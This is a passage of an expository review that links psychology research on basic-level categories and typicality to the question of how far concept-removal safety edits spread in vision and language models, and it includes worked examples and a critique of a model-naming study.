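# Basic-Level Categories in Vision and Language Models, and How Far Safety Edits Spread

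## Category levels, typical members and edits to trained models

Human categories come in levels. A beagle is a dog and a dog is an animal, but most people who see a beagle will call it a dog. Psychologists call this preferred middle level the basic level. "Animal", above it, is a superordinate category, and "beagle", below it, is a subordinate one. Some members of a category also seem more typical than others. For example, people judge a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Psychologists have documented both patterns in people since the 1970s, and researchers now look for them in vision and language models, which learn categories from images and text.

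A safety edit changes a trained model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or its activations (the numbers it computes for each input) to stop an unwanted kind of output. Suppose a developer removes "weapon" from a model that generates images. The edit should also remove rifles and machetes but leave kitchen knives, which people need for harmless images such as recipe illustrations. If models organize concepts roughly as people do, the category level of the edited word and the typicality of its members might help the developer predict which of these the edit will remove.

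### The experiments behind the basic level

Most of what psychologists mean by the basic level goes back to Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*. Their starting point was that the attributes of real things come in bundles. Creatures with feathers usually have wings, and creatures with fur usually don't. A useful category follows such a bundle. "Furniture" is too broad for that, because its members have almost nothing in common, and "kitchen chair" is too narrow, because kitchen chairs share nearly everything with other chairs. (Later researchers turned this intuition into formulas, among them Corter and Gluck (1992), whose measure predicts the basic level in natural and artificial hierarchies.)

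To test the idea, Rosch and colleagues drew up nine hierarchies of common English nouns, each with one broad term, three middle terms and six narrow ones. One hierarchy went from furniture to table, lamp and chair, and then to kitchen chair, living room chair and so on. In the first experiment, 200 students wrote down every attribute they could think of for nine names, all from the same level. An attribute counted if at least six of the 20 students who saw a name listed it, and seven judges then corrected the tallies. Furniture had no common attributes. Tables, lamps and chairs averaged 7.0, and the narrow terms below them averaged 7.8. The attributes for chair included legs, a seat and a back, and kitchen chair had no additional ones. Vehicles gained more at the narrow level (from 1 to 11.7 to 16.8), but the larger increase was still between the broad and middle levels.

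In the second experiment, students described, step by step, the muscle movements they make when they use each object. Coders counted a movement as common only if at least four students described the same body part making it at the same point in the same activity. Furniture had one common movement, while the middle-level terms under it averaged 11.7 and the subordinate terms 12.3. For tools, the figures were 2, 19.2 and 18.0. People have a routine for sitting down on a chair or swinging a hammer, but hardly any for using furniture or tools in general.

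Both of these tests relied on words, so the researchers next tested shape. They gathered at least 100 pictures for each of 16 categories, such as cars, cats and chairs, discarded the unusable ones and picked four per category at random. They then traced the outlines, scaled them to the same size and measured how much pairs of them overlapped. In 15 of 16 comparisons, two objects from the same basic category overlapped more than two objects that shared only a superordinate. Objects from the same subordinate category overlapped somewhat more still, but the increase was much smaller. In a follow-up, the researchers merged pairs of outlines into one averaged drawing and asked other students what it showed. When both outlines came from the same basic category, students named 25 of the 32 drawings correctly. When the outlines came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a bed, students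 did no better than chance at picking even the superordinate (here, furniture), once the researchers excluded drawings in which one of the objects was still recognizable.

All of these measures rise steeply from the superordinate to the basic level and then flatten out. They show the level at which members of a category start to have much in common, but they don't explain why anyone would prefer "chair" to "kitchen chair", since kitchen chairs are at least as alike as chairs in general. The evidence that the basic level has an advantage over the levels both above and below it comes from how quickly people categorize objects and which names they use for them.

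In the speed test, 45 students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. A third heard only superordinate names, a third only basic names and a third only subordinate names. Correct matches took 535 milliseconds on average at the basic level, 591 at the superordinate level and 659 at the subordinate level. The subordinate group was slowest even though nobody had to tell one kind of chair from another, because mismatched names always came from a different superordinate category (a photograph of a chair with the name "delicious apple", for example).

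In the naming test, students wrote a name under each picture. Of 1,618 names, 1,595 were at the basic level. Students preferred basic-level names even in packets that contained two kinds of chair, where "chair" did not distinguish them. Word frequency could explain this result, so Rosch and colleagues checked it. In nine of the 15 cases with usable counts, the superordinate word was more frequent than the basic-level word, yet students almost never used it. The researchers had no counts for the subordinates, which are mostly phrases, so people might still avoid "kitchen chair" because it is long and rare. In 1982, Murphy and Smith used artificial categories and controlled for such differences between the names, and the basic level kept its advantage. The same confound applies to models, which learn from text in which "dog" is far more common than "beagle".

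In the 1976 study, the researchers expected maple, trout and sparrow to be basic, following anthropologists who had studied how traditional societies name plants and animals. Their Californian students instead treated tree, fish and bird as basic. "Weapon" was one of 13 candidate superordinates but not one of the nine that passed the selection criteria, which required judges to agree unanimously on where each item belonged and on its common subordinates. Calling "gun" or "knife" a basic-level weapon is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from chairs and hammers, but the study did not measure it.

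### Typical members, prototypes and exemplars

Categories are arranged in levels, and the members within each category differ in typicality, or how well they fit people's idea of it. Eleanor Rosch showed in 1973, using six items from each of eight categories, that people rate typicality reliably and that the ratings predict how quickly people verify sentences such as "a robin is a bird". Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, extended the ratings to ten categories, including weapons, with 50 to 60 members each. The 209 raters agreed closely. When she split them randomly into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category.

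To explain why people agree so well on which members of a category are typical, Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed in *Family Resemblances* that a typical member shares many attributes with the other members and few with members of other categories. They asked 400 students to list attributes for 20 items in each of six categories. They scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. The rank correlation between family resemblance and typicality was high in all six categories, from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

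The typicality ranking of weapons begins with gun, knife, sword and bomb and ends with scissors, words, foot and screwdriver. The five most typical weapons have nine attributes in common and the five least typical have none, so no list of features fits every weapon. Rosch and Mervis also found that poor examples of one category tend to be better examples of another, as a screwdriver would be of tools. Basic-level categories such as cars, chairs and lamps also have better and worse members. When Rosch and Mervis repeated the attribute test on photographs of such objects, typicality again correlated with shared attributes (0.69 to 0.94).

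Membership becomes less certain near a category's edge. McCloskey and Glucksberg, in *Natural categories*, asked people whether items belonged to categories. For intermediate cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, participants disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. A kitchen knife is plausibly another such case. "Knife" is the second most typical weapon on the 1975 list, yet most people would put a kitchen knife among the utensils. Even people have no fully settled answer to whether an edit to "weapon" *should* remove it.

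A prototype is the central tendency of a category, against which people judge its members. In the simplest version of prototype theory, people store something like an average bird and compare each new animal with it. Rosch and Mervis, more cautiously, said they were describing the structure of categories, not modeling how the mind processes them. The main rival is exemplar theory, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978. In this theory, people store individual birds they have encountered instead of an average. They classify a new animal by adding up its similarity to the stored birds and comparing the total with the totals for other categories.

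Prototype and exemplar theories make the same predictions for most of the classic findings. Both predict that people will find a robin typical, because it is close to the average bird and also to many remembered birds. Their predictions differ when a category's members fall into separate clusters. Spoons, for example, tend to be either small and metal or large and wooden. A medium-sized spoon of half metal and half wood would be near the average but resemble hardly any spoon that people own, so prototype theory predicts that people will find it typical and exemplar theory predicts that they won't. The dispute also applies loosely to models. If a model encodes something like an average weapon, an edit could target that average, and its effect should weaken with distance from it. If the model instead relies on many separate patterns for guns, blades and bombs, an edit built from pictures of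 guns might not affect machetes.

### When the preferred level moves

The basic level depends on the viewer's expertise. One participant in the 1976 study, a former airplane mechanic, listed far more attributes for airplanes than the students did, and he usually pictured a plane's underside and engines. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, followed this up with 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years of experience. Each group served as the novices in the other group's field, so the same people could be compared with and without expertise.

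The shift appeared in all three of their tasks. Outside their field, participants listed many more new features for "bird" or "dog" than for "robin" or "beagle", but within it they listed almost as many at the specific level as at the basic level. When they named pictures as fast as they could, they used specific names on 57 percent of trials in their own field and 21 percent outside it. In their own field, bird experts used specific names on 74 percent of trials and dog experts on 40 percent. Tanaka and Taylor attribute this gap to the hobbies, since birdwatching consists mostly of identifying species on sight, whereas dog people tend to breed, train or groom one or two breeds. In the speed test, the dog experts confirmed a dog's breed in 608 milliseconds and that it was a dog in 630. For birds, they took 824 milliseconds at the specific level and 737 at the basic level.

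Tanaka and Taylor argue that expertise makes the subordinate level easier to reach without moving the basic level down to it. They distinguish two meanings of "basic level" that usually refer to the same level but differ for these experts. One is the level people use first. The other is the broadest level at which the members still look alike and share attributes, which is "dog" for breeders and non-experts alike. This distinction will matter for models because a model could easily name things at one level while its internal groupings are tightest at another.

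People respond to atypical members of a category a little as if they were experts on them. Murphy and Brownell found in 1985 that people confirm that a picture shows a penguin faster than they confirm that it shows a bird. They proposed, and Tanaka and Taylor agree, that people are fastest with categories that are both informative and distinctive. "Robin" and "penguin" are both informative, but penguins are more distinctive because robins look much like other small birds. Rosch and colleagues had already guessed the same about beanbag chairs and flamingos, and expected that people would also name such things more specifically.

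Marc Macé and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who see a photograph very briefly can tell that it shows an animal sooner than they can tell that it shows a bird or a dog. This is hard to reconcile with the original claim that people recognize an object at its basic level first and then work out its other categories. In experiments by Murphy and Wisniewski from 1989, people were as fast with superordinate names as with basic ones when the object appeared in a fitting setting. Ordinary adults strongly prefer the basic level in everyday naming, but this preference varies with knowledge, typicality, context and viewing time.

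### Models, edits and how far they spread

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, called the input's representation at that layer. One can think of each representation as a point in a space with many dimensions, and of similar inputs as nearby points. A direction is a line in that space along which the model encodes a concept more or less strongly. For example, pictures of weapons might lie further along one direction than pictures of teapots do.

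Developers have four main ways to edit what a trained model does with a concept:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, which adjusts the weights little by little until the model responds to "weapon" as it would to some harmless prompt.
- In a closed-form weight change, the developer writes the desired behavior as an equation and solves it for the new weights in a single step.
- Unlearning typically means training the model to do worse on the data it should forget while holding its performance steady on the data it should keep.
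- Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs.

These types of edit overlap, since unlearning is as much a goal as a technique and developers often pursue it by fine-tuning. Researchers use the term "concept erasure" for any edit meant to stop an image generator from producing a named concept, whatever the technique.

Any of these edits can affect concepts that the developer never named. If an edit removes "gun", its effect on "rifle", a kind of gun, is downward spread, and its effect on "sword", a sibling of "gun" under "weapon", is sideways spread. Whether spread is welcome depends on the purpose of the edit. A developer who removes "weapon" wants the edit to reach everything below it, including rifles and machetes, while one who removes a cartoon character at its owner's request wants other cartoons left unchanged. The kitchen knife is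 a difficult case because it is both a weapon and a kitchen utensil, and the developer presumably wants the edit to spread to weapons but not to kitchen utensils.

Category structure can help a developer foresee any of this only if models have that structure, and even then it may not help. A model that labels a photograph "dog" may do so only because the people who wrote its training captions used that word. Stronger evidence of the structure would be representations that group most cleanly at the level of dogs and chairs, with typical members near the middle of each group.

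The other question is whether such structure predicts how far an edit spreads better than similarity alone. An edit to "gun" will probably affect "rifle" more than "sword" whether or not category level matters, because a rifle is more like a gun. Category level adds predictive value only if two equally similar pairs of concepts respond differently to an edit because of their positions in the hierarchy. A controlled test would edit concepts at all three levels while holding word frequency, wording and edit strength fixed. No known study does all of that, so most of the evidence on this question is indirect.

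Typicality is hard to separate from similarity. Rosch and Mervis mapped weapons by how similar people judged them to be, and found a correlation of 0.95 between an item's family resemblance and its closeness to the center of the map. In people, then, the typical members of a category are very nearly the ones most similar to all the rest. If an edit to "weapon" affects guns more than screwdrivers, typicality and similarity explain the result equally well.

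## What theory predicts about levels and edits

A theory can say whether category level should predict how far an edit spreads only if it explains what makes a level basic and how a change to one item carries over to others. Psychologists have mostly worked on the first problem and network theorists on the second, and both problems have fairly precise answers in simple cases. Together, the answers show why it will be hard to distinguish an effect of category level from an effect of similarity.

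### What makes a level basic

In 1976, Rosch and colleagues suggested a measure called cue validity, the probability that an item belongs to a category given that it has some feature. Wings have high cue validity for "bird" because a thing with wings is often a bird. Gregory Murphy pointed out in 1982 that this measure can't identify the basic level. Every bird is an animal, so a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. The same holds for any feature and any two nested categories, so the broadest category always has the highest cue validity or ties for it.

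The reverse probability, that a member of the category has the feature, tends to be highest for the narrowest category, since robins vary less than birds do. Jones proposed multiplying the two probabilities in 1983, but when Corter and Gluck tried this on the attributes that people had listed for fruit, furniture and musical instruments, the superordinate category scored highest in seven of nine cases.

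Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, started from what categories are for. If someone tells you that a thing is a bird, you can guess more of its features. Suppose a fraction P(f) of all items have feature f, and you guess that an item has it at that same rate, which is roughly how people behave in guessing experiments. You will then correctly guess that the feature is present with probability P(f)². Once you know that the item belongs to category c, the probability becomes P(f|c)². The difference is your gain from knowing the category, and you get it only as often as members of c turn up, which is P(c). Category utility adds these gains over all features and averages them over the n categories at a level:

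$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} P(c)\sum_{f}\left[P(f\mid c)^2-P(f)^2\right]$$

Corter and Gluck give the example of tabloids. Say a third of newspapers are tabloids, and 90 percent of tabloids have a picture on the cover, compared with 60 percent of all newspapers. The cover picture then adds about 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36), or 0.15, to the utility of "tabloid". Black ink adds nothing, because all newspapers use it.

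On the lists for fruit, furniture and instruments, the basic level had the highest category utility in all nine cases. This test was a little too easy, because the calculation for fruit included only fruit. Learning that something was a fruit therefore added no information, and the superordinate had to score zero. When Corter and Gluck added an invented rival superordinate to each hierarchy, the basic level scored highest in only five of the nine cases. They think the rival made the superordinates look too distinctive, because it shared no features with them. When they let the rival share two features with fruit, "apple" and "peach" again scored higher than "fruit". The score therefore depends heavily on which other categories are included, and it isn't obvious which ones to include for a trained model.

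Artificial categories make a cleaner test because the experimenter decides which features each category has. For the made-up tools in Murphy and Smith's 1982 experiment, category utility was 0.31 at the superordinate level, 0.47 at the middle level and 0.30 at the subordinate level. People took 879, 678 and 723 milliseconds to verify names at those levels. Category utility correctly predicts the fastest level, but it is about equal for the other two, even though people were much slower at the superordinate level than at the subordinate level. In 1983, Hoffmann and Ziessler built three hierarchies whose shared features favored the top, middle or bottom level, and people responded fastest at the favored level. Category utility was also highest at that level in two of the hierarchies and tied for highest in the third. So the arrangement of features alone can produce a basic level, and it need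 not be the middle one.

### A worked example

An invented world of eight items shows how the formula works. The animals are two dogs (beagle and poodle) and two birds (robin and sparrow), and the vehicles are two cars (sedan and convertible) and two boats (canoe and ferry). Each superordinate category, such as animal, has s features that all its members share and no other item has. Each basic category, such as dog, has b such features, and each subordinate category, such as beagle, has u. A beagle therefore has s + b + u features.

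In a "basic-heavy" version of this world, with s = 1, b = 6 and u = 1, category utility is highest at the basic level (1.34, compared with 1.06 for the superordinate level and 0.73 for the subordinate level). In an "even" version with three features of each kind, it is highest at the superordinate level (1.31, compared with 1.22 for the basic level and 0.80 for the subordinate level). The basic level in this tree has higher utility than the superordinate level whenever 2b + u is greater than 4s, and it nearly always has higher utility than the subordinate level. The vehicles in the 1976 attribute lists look basic-heavy.

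Dividing by n penalizes each additional category. Without that division, the totals in the basic-heavy world would be 2.1, 5.4 and 5.9, and the narrowest level would score highest, because splitting a category never makes its members' features harder to guess. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) proposes that people learn the categories with the most mutual information with the features they experience, meaning the categories that most reduce uncertainty about those features. Mutual information can't fall when a category splits either, so something else has to limit the number of categories. For people, the limit might be memory or the effort of learning words. It is less clear what would limit the number in a large network.

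The same eight items can show how an edit spreads. A linear model gives each feature a weight and scores an item by adding up the weights of its features. Suppose the score controls how readily the model produces a picture of the item, and a developer wants to lower it for beagles. One gradient step (the small change to the weights that lowers the score fastest) reduces the weights of all the beagle's features equally and leaves the other weights unchanged. In the basic-heavy world, the poodle has seven of the beagle's eight features, so its score falls by 7/8 as much as the beagle's. The robin has one of them, so its score falls by 1/8 as much. The canoe has none, so its score doesn't change.

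In general, the step's effect on another item is proportional to the inner product of the two items' feature vectors. For features that are either present or absent, the inner product is the number of features the items share.

| | Basic-heavy world (1, 6, 1) | Even world (3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the superordinate level | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Utility of the basic level | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Utility of the subordinate level | 0.73 | 0.80 |
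| Effect of a beagle edit on the poodle | 7/8 | 6/9 |
| Effect of a beagle edit on the robin | 1/8 | 3/9 |
| Effect of a beagle edit on the canoe | 0 | 0 |

In the basic-heavy world, the effect drops steeply at the boundary between dogs and birds. The model contains no levels, and the drop comes from the number of shared features, which also gives the basic level its high utility. The drop is therefore an effect of similarity, and it isn't evidence that the model treats "dog" as a unit.

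The model also predicts that edits to broad categories will look weak. If the developer averages the step over both dogs, each dog's score falls by 7.5 units, the mean of 8 and 7. If the step averages over all four animals, each score falls by only 4.25 units, the mean of 8, 7, 1 and 1. Editing "animal" affects the beagle a little more than half as much as editing "dog" does, because much of the step goes to features of birds. Researchers would find this difference if they gave every edit the same number of steps, but they might not if they continued each edit until the concept was gone. This is one reason it matters how they match the strength of edits.

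These predictions assume that items have fixed features of equal importance, that every item is equally common, that the edit is one small step, and that no other training objective opposes it. Deep networks may violate all of these assumptions. The effect of a small enough step still depends on an inner product, but now the inner product is between the gradients of the two items' outputs, which measure how each output responds to each weight. These gradients change as the weights change, and real edits usually take many steps. Real edits also often include a second objective that protects other concepts, which could reduce the spread to a poodle well below what the shared features would suggest.

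Items in a language model don't have fixed vectors either. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about a thousand words in a neutral prompt and in five others that drew attention to things such as a word's category or the feelings it evokes. They measured how each word's representation moved. The words moved in many different directions, and the most common direction accounted for less than 15 percent of the variation in every model they tested. They did not edit the models. But if the representation of "beagle" depends on the prompt, its inner product with "poodle" probably does too, and an edit that spreads to poodles in one prompt may not in another.

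### Networks learn broad distinctions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out what happens when a network has to learn its own representations. Their network is still linear, but it has a hidden layer between its input, which identifies an item, and its output, which lists the item's properties. The hidden layer changes how the network learns, because each layer of weights learns at a rate that depends on the other, but it doesn't let the network compute anything new.

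Saxe and colleagues break the table of items and properties down into separate distinctions, such as animals versus plants or birds versus fish, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each distinction gets a number, its singular value, that measures how much of the table it accounts for. When the weights start out small, the time the network needs to learn a distinction is roughly proportional to one divided by this number. Broad distinctions involve more items and so usually have larger singular values. The network therefore separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and only later one bird from another. Without the hidden layer, it would learn all of these at about the same time. (Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar coarse-to-fine order from how often words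 appear near each other.)

In the invented world, the network learns the superordinate distinction first, even in the basic-heavy version, where the basic level has the highest category utility. But dogs versus birds takes only about 14 percent longer to learn than animals versus vehicles, while beagles versus poodles takes about four times as long.

The basic level needs a separate explanation, as Saxe and colleagues recognize. If singular values measure how coherent a category is, superordinate categories always have larger values than basic-level ones in an ordinary hierarchy. Basic-level categories can have larger values only when neighboring categories are negatively similar, so that an item with the features of a dog is unusually likely to lack those of a bird. In the basic-heavy world, the squared singular values are 15 + 2q for animals versus vehicles and 15 − 2q for dogs versus birds,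 where q is the inner product of a dog and a bird. Since q is 1, the broad distinction has the larger value, 17 to 13. The basic level would have the larger value only if q were negative, which can't happen when features are coded as present or absent but can when a representation records how each item differs from the average.

Saxe and colleagues also point out that broad-to-fine learning need not conflict with the basic-level advantage, because infants learn this way before they can talk, while most evidence for the advantage comes from naming at later ages.

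Their theory also covers a case close to an edit, in which the trained network learns a new fact about one item, such as "a pine has property x", and only the weights from the hidden layer to that property change. The network then extends the property to other items in proportion to the inner product of their hidden representations with the pine's. This is the same rule as in the linear model, with learned representations in place of raw features.

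How far the fact spreads depends on how much the network has learned. Early in training, when the network in the invented world can tell animals from vehicles but can't make finer distinctions, a new fact about beagles spreads to robins at full strength. After training is complete in the basic-heavy world, the fact spreads to poodles at 0.59 of full strength and to robins at 0.05. With the raw features, those figures were 0.88 and 0.13. The order is the same but the amounts differ, so even in a linear network one can't work out the size of the spread from a list of features. As children get older, they similarly extend new facts to fewer distantly related things.

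In the theory, each distinction corresponds to an axis in the hidden layer, and an item's typicality is its position on that axis. The most typical birds are at one end of the bird–fish axis and the most typical fish are at the other. This suggests looking for typical members at the extremes of a direction, rather than in the middle of a cluster, where prototypes are usually pictured. An edit that deleted the bird–fish axis would change robins more than penguins, but it would also change typical fish.

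Saxe and colleagues show that a network doesn't learn a category at all, and so has no axis for it, when the category has too few members and features relative to the background noise. The threshold is low. In an environment of 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, 40 objects that share 40 features can be enough. But a rare harm category could still fall below the threshold, and then an edit would have no learned category to spread along.

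### How the examples set the breadth

A developer usually edits a concept with examples, such as pictures or prompts. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, studied how people use examples to judge how broadly a new word applies. They told 22 students that a puppet had its own words for things, showed them one or three pictures of, say, a "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 pictures. The results are averages over trials with animals, vegetables and vehicles. After seeing one Dalmatian, students chose 96 percent of the other Dalmatians, 76 percent of the basic-level matches (other dogs) and 9 percent of the superordinate matches (other animals). After three Dalmatians, the figures were 95, 16 and 1 percent. After three different dogs, students chose 91 percent of the other dogs, and after three different animals, they chose nearly all the animals.

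Two more Dalmatians made a big difference even though they don't rule out "dog" as the meaning. Xu and Tenenbaum explain this with the size principle. If "fep" meant "dog" and the examples were a random sample of feps, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three to be Dalmatians. If a word names a category that includes all n examples, the probability of those examples is one over the size of the category, raised to the power n. If there were twice as many dogs as Dalmatians, one example would favor "Dalmatian" by a factor of two, and three examples would favor it by a factor of eight. People also start with expectations about which categories are likely to have names, and with one example those expectations are enough to make "dog" the usual guess.

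By analogy, an edit to "weapon" that uses only pictures of handguns should spread less widely than one that uses guns, swords and bombs. The inner-product account agrees with that. The two accounts disagree about what happens when a developer adds more examples of the same kind. In the linear model, three nearly identical Dalmatians produce the same average step as one. Taking more steps strengthens the effect on Dalmatians and on other dogs in the same ratio, so the edit never narrows. Narrowing would require something like the assumption that the examples are a random sample of the concept, and an ordinary gradient step doesn't include one. (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, who ran a version of the task on image networks, added the narrowing by hand.)

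It is also unclear whether people reason this way. In *Word learning as category formation*, Caplan (2025) reanalyzed a large set of later experiments and found that breadth of generalization depended independently on the number of examples and on whether people saw them together or one after another. People generalized more broadly when the same examples came one at a time. The size principle doesn't predict this, because it depends only on which examples a person has seen. Caplan proposes instead that people build a category from the features they notice and then revise it only as needed. For example, the spots are hard to miss when people see three Dalmatians side by side. Both effects vanished in the second half of the experiments, when people had got used to the task and chose narrow meanings whatever they saw. For edits, these results suggest that the order and grouping of the examples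 may matter as well as their range. This is plausible for networks, because their training generally depends on the order of the data.

### What damage removes first

Brain disease also suggests predictions, because it shows what happens when a system loses categories it has already learned. In semantic dementia, parts of the temporal lobes waste away and patients gradually lose knowledge of what words and objects mean. In 1975, Elizabeth Warrington described patients who could still tell that a picture showed an animal but no longer knew which animal or much about it. Patients also lose knowledge of an object's distinctive features before the features it shares with similar objects. In a 2003 study by Sasha Bozeat and colleagues, patients who drew objects from memory left out unusual features and sometimes added common ones, such as four legs on a duck.

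Timothy Rogers, James McClelland, Karalyn Patterson and colleagues reproduced much of this pattern in 2004 with a network that had learned to link the names, descriptions and appearance of objects. As they removed more of its connections, the network lost specific knowledge first, because similar items have similar representations. A small disturbance can turn the pattern for a beagle into the pattern for a poodle, but turning it into the pattern for a canoe takes a large one. In the basic-heavy world, the beagle differs from the poodle in two features, from the robin in 14 and from the canoe in 16.

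Patients lose "dog" sooner than "animal", and by a wider margin than we would expect from those numbers. Rogers and Patterson reported in 2007 that patients categorized objects more accurately at the superordinate level than at the basic level, the reverse of the usual pattern. Healthy people showed the same reversal when they had to answer very quickly. This fits the theory that networks represent broad distinctions most robustly and that the basic level has its advantage only when the system is intact and has enough time. Word frequency and familiarity complicate the comparison, since patients retain common words and familiar objects for longer.

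Dementia is a loose analogy for safety edits, because the disease damages a whole brain region, while a safety edit targets one concept. Saxe and colleagues also list dementia among the things their linear theory doesn't capture. The analogy works best for edits that are so strong that they degrade the model generally. Such an edit to "gun" might leave a model able to draw dogs but not to distinguish breeds, and a test that checked only for dogs would miss this harm.

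### Three rival predictions

These theories lead to three different predictions about how far an edit will spread. Suppose a developer removes "sparrow" from an image generator, then checks whether the edit also affected ostriches and bats. Suppose also that the model represents ostriches and bats as equally similar to sparrows, which is possible because bats, like sparrows, are small and fly.

**Spread drops sharply at the basic-level boundary.** On this view, the edit affects ostriches more than bats because ostriches are birds. This requires a mechanism that groups birds together more than their shared features would. Captions could provide one, since the word "bird" appears with pictures of ostriches and sparrows but rarely with pictures of bats. A steep drop between birds and other animals would not be enough to confirm this view, because a steep drop also occurs in the basic-heavy world,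 which has no such mechanism.

**Spread falls smoothly with similarity.** Under this pattern, the edit affects ostriches and bats equally. The inner-product account predicts this pattern, provided that similarity is measured in the representations that the edit acts on. Human similarity ratings could lead to the wrong prediction, and so could distance in a dictionary hierarchy, since a single step in the tree can cross a wide gap or a narrow one.

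**Spread follows the edited word, not the category.** If this is right, an edit to "sparrow" changes what the model does with prompts that contain the word and has little effect on ostriches or bats. An edit to "gun" might leave "firearm" intact, though the two words name almost the same things. This prediction is easy to confuse with the first when the edited word is basic-level, because basic-level words are short and common, and an edit to a common word may have wide effects for that reason alone. Words with two meanings help to separate the two predictions. If a developer erases "crane" using only pictures of the bird and the model also stops drawing construction cranes, the edit has followed the word. The prediction is less applicable to image classifiers that learn numbered classes, since these models have no words for an edit to follow.

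## Which level models use when they name things

The simplest way to look for a basic level in a model is to show it pictures and see which names it gives. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and Molmo 7B-D, two small open vision-language models (models that take pictures and text and answer in text). They showed each model 28,250 pictures, 50 from each of the 565 categories in the Ecoset image collection, and asked it to describe the main subject "in minimal words". They counted an answer as basic-level if it contained Ecoset's name for the category, such as "airplane" or "anteater". By this count, Llama used the basic level in 60 percent of its answers and Molmo in 52 percent. The researchers conclude that both models prefer the basic level, as people do.

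They also looked for two finer patterns that psychologists have described in people. They expected fewer basic-level names for non-living things than for living ones, and fewer from experts than from novices. To imitate expertise, they told the model to state the word for an expert on the pictured object, say that it was one, and then describe the object as that expert. Their counts give these rates of basic-level answers:

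| | Llama 3.2 Vision | Molmo 7B-D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, all pictures | 60.3% | 52.3% |
| Ordinary prompt, living things | 63.0% | 54.0% |
| Ordinary prompt, non-living things | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| Expert prompt, all pictures | 54.4% | 49.2% |
| Expert prompt, living things | 60.0% | 48.9% |
| Expert prompt, non-living things | 51.3% | 49.4% |

### What a 60 percent match rate means

Sawyer and colleagues treat a basic-level rate above 50 percent as a sign of a preference, reasoning that people use the basic level most. But that threshold is a convention, since the most common of three levels could account for as little as 34 percent of the names. The study also counts every answer without the expected word as superordinate or subordinate, so a model would lower its rate by mistakenly calling an anteater a pig or by writing "plane" for "airplane". The scoring can also raise the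 rate, because "hot-air balloon" is a subordinate name but counts as basic-level when the expected word is "balloon". Measuring a preference would require the number of correct names at each level, which the study's counts don't include.

Another problem is that Ecoset's categories were chosen partly by how often people use the words, so a model that simply favored common nouns would also score well. The human experiments had the same frequency confound, but here it is built into the definition of "basic".

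The paper's z-scores, which measure how large a difference is relative to chance variation, are much too large. For living against non-living things, recalculating from the counts gives about 7 instead of 38 for Llama and 4.4 instead of 30 for Molmo. For the expert prompt, it gives about 14 instead of 77 for Llama and 7.3 instead of 17 for Molmo. These four differences are still significant, but the difference between living and non-living things in Molmo under the expert prompt is not, with a z-score of −0.7 instead of 9.

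Even the corrected scores probably overstate the evidence about living things. The test treats the pictures as independent, but they come in batches of 50 from the same category. If a model nearly always gives the expected word for some categories and hardly ever for others, the comparison is effectively between 204 living categories and 361 non-living ones. A gap of three or four points could then easily be chance. This problem affects the expert comparison less, because it uses the same pictures with both prompts.

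The drop under the expert prompt is hard to interpret. Human experts use fewer basic-level names in their own field because they use more specific ones, but the study shows only that the expected word appeared less often. Part of the drop could come from the limit of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, since the model had to use some of them to state its profession. In the paper's example, the model's answer identifies it as a "Marinier" and then describes "a black anchor with a yellow rope", where "anchor" is still a basic-level name.

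Leong and Lake (2024), in *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies*, had already tested whether an expert role leads models to use more specific names. They tested two earlier vision-language models, GPT-4V and LLaVA, and assigned the role in the system prompt, a preamble that sets how a model responds. GPT-4V gave more specific names in the expert's field, but LLaVA did not. Unexpectedly, GPT-4V also gave less specific names outside that field. As a bird expert, it used basic-level names for dogs more often than it did with no role.

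Leong and Lake infer that GPT-4V starts with a moderate level of expertise, which a prompt can raise or lower. Role-play would explain the result about as well, since a model imitating a birdwatcher might well imitate someone who doesn't know dog breeds. Human experts reach their level of naming through years of learning, but a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. So the level at which a model names things is at least partly a matter of style.

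Sawyer and colleagues had no human names for their pictures to compare with the models' names. *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023) describes a dataset of such names, ManyNames, with 36 from online workers for each of about 25,000 pictured objects. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) used it to test whether models vary their names as people do, and found only a weak to moderate match. A model can thus say "dog" about as often as people do overall but differ from them in which pictures get varied names.

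Newer models also tend to use broad names. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) reports that vision-language models that reason before they answer give mostly correct but often too generic names for pictures of closely related classes. The paper samples 64 answers per picture, since a model may know the narrower name but seldom produce it. "Generic" here only means broader than the label. Some labels give a car's make, model and year, so an answer could be too generic for the test and still be well below the basic level.

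### Below and above the basic level

Researchers can test a text-only language model by checking which kinds of dog it lists first, and whether it links them more readily to "dog" or to "animal". Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, 2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 basic-level things, such as dogs, pasta and fir trees. They then gave the same task to eight open models, two of which also accept images.

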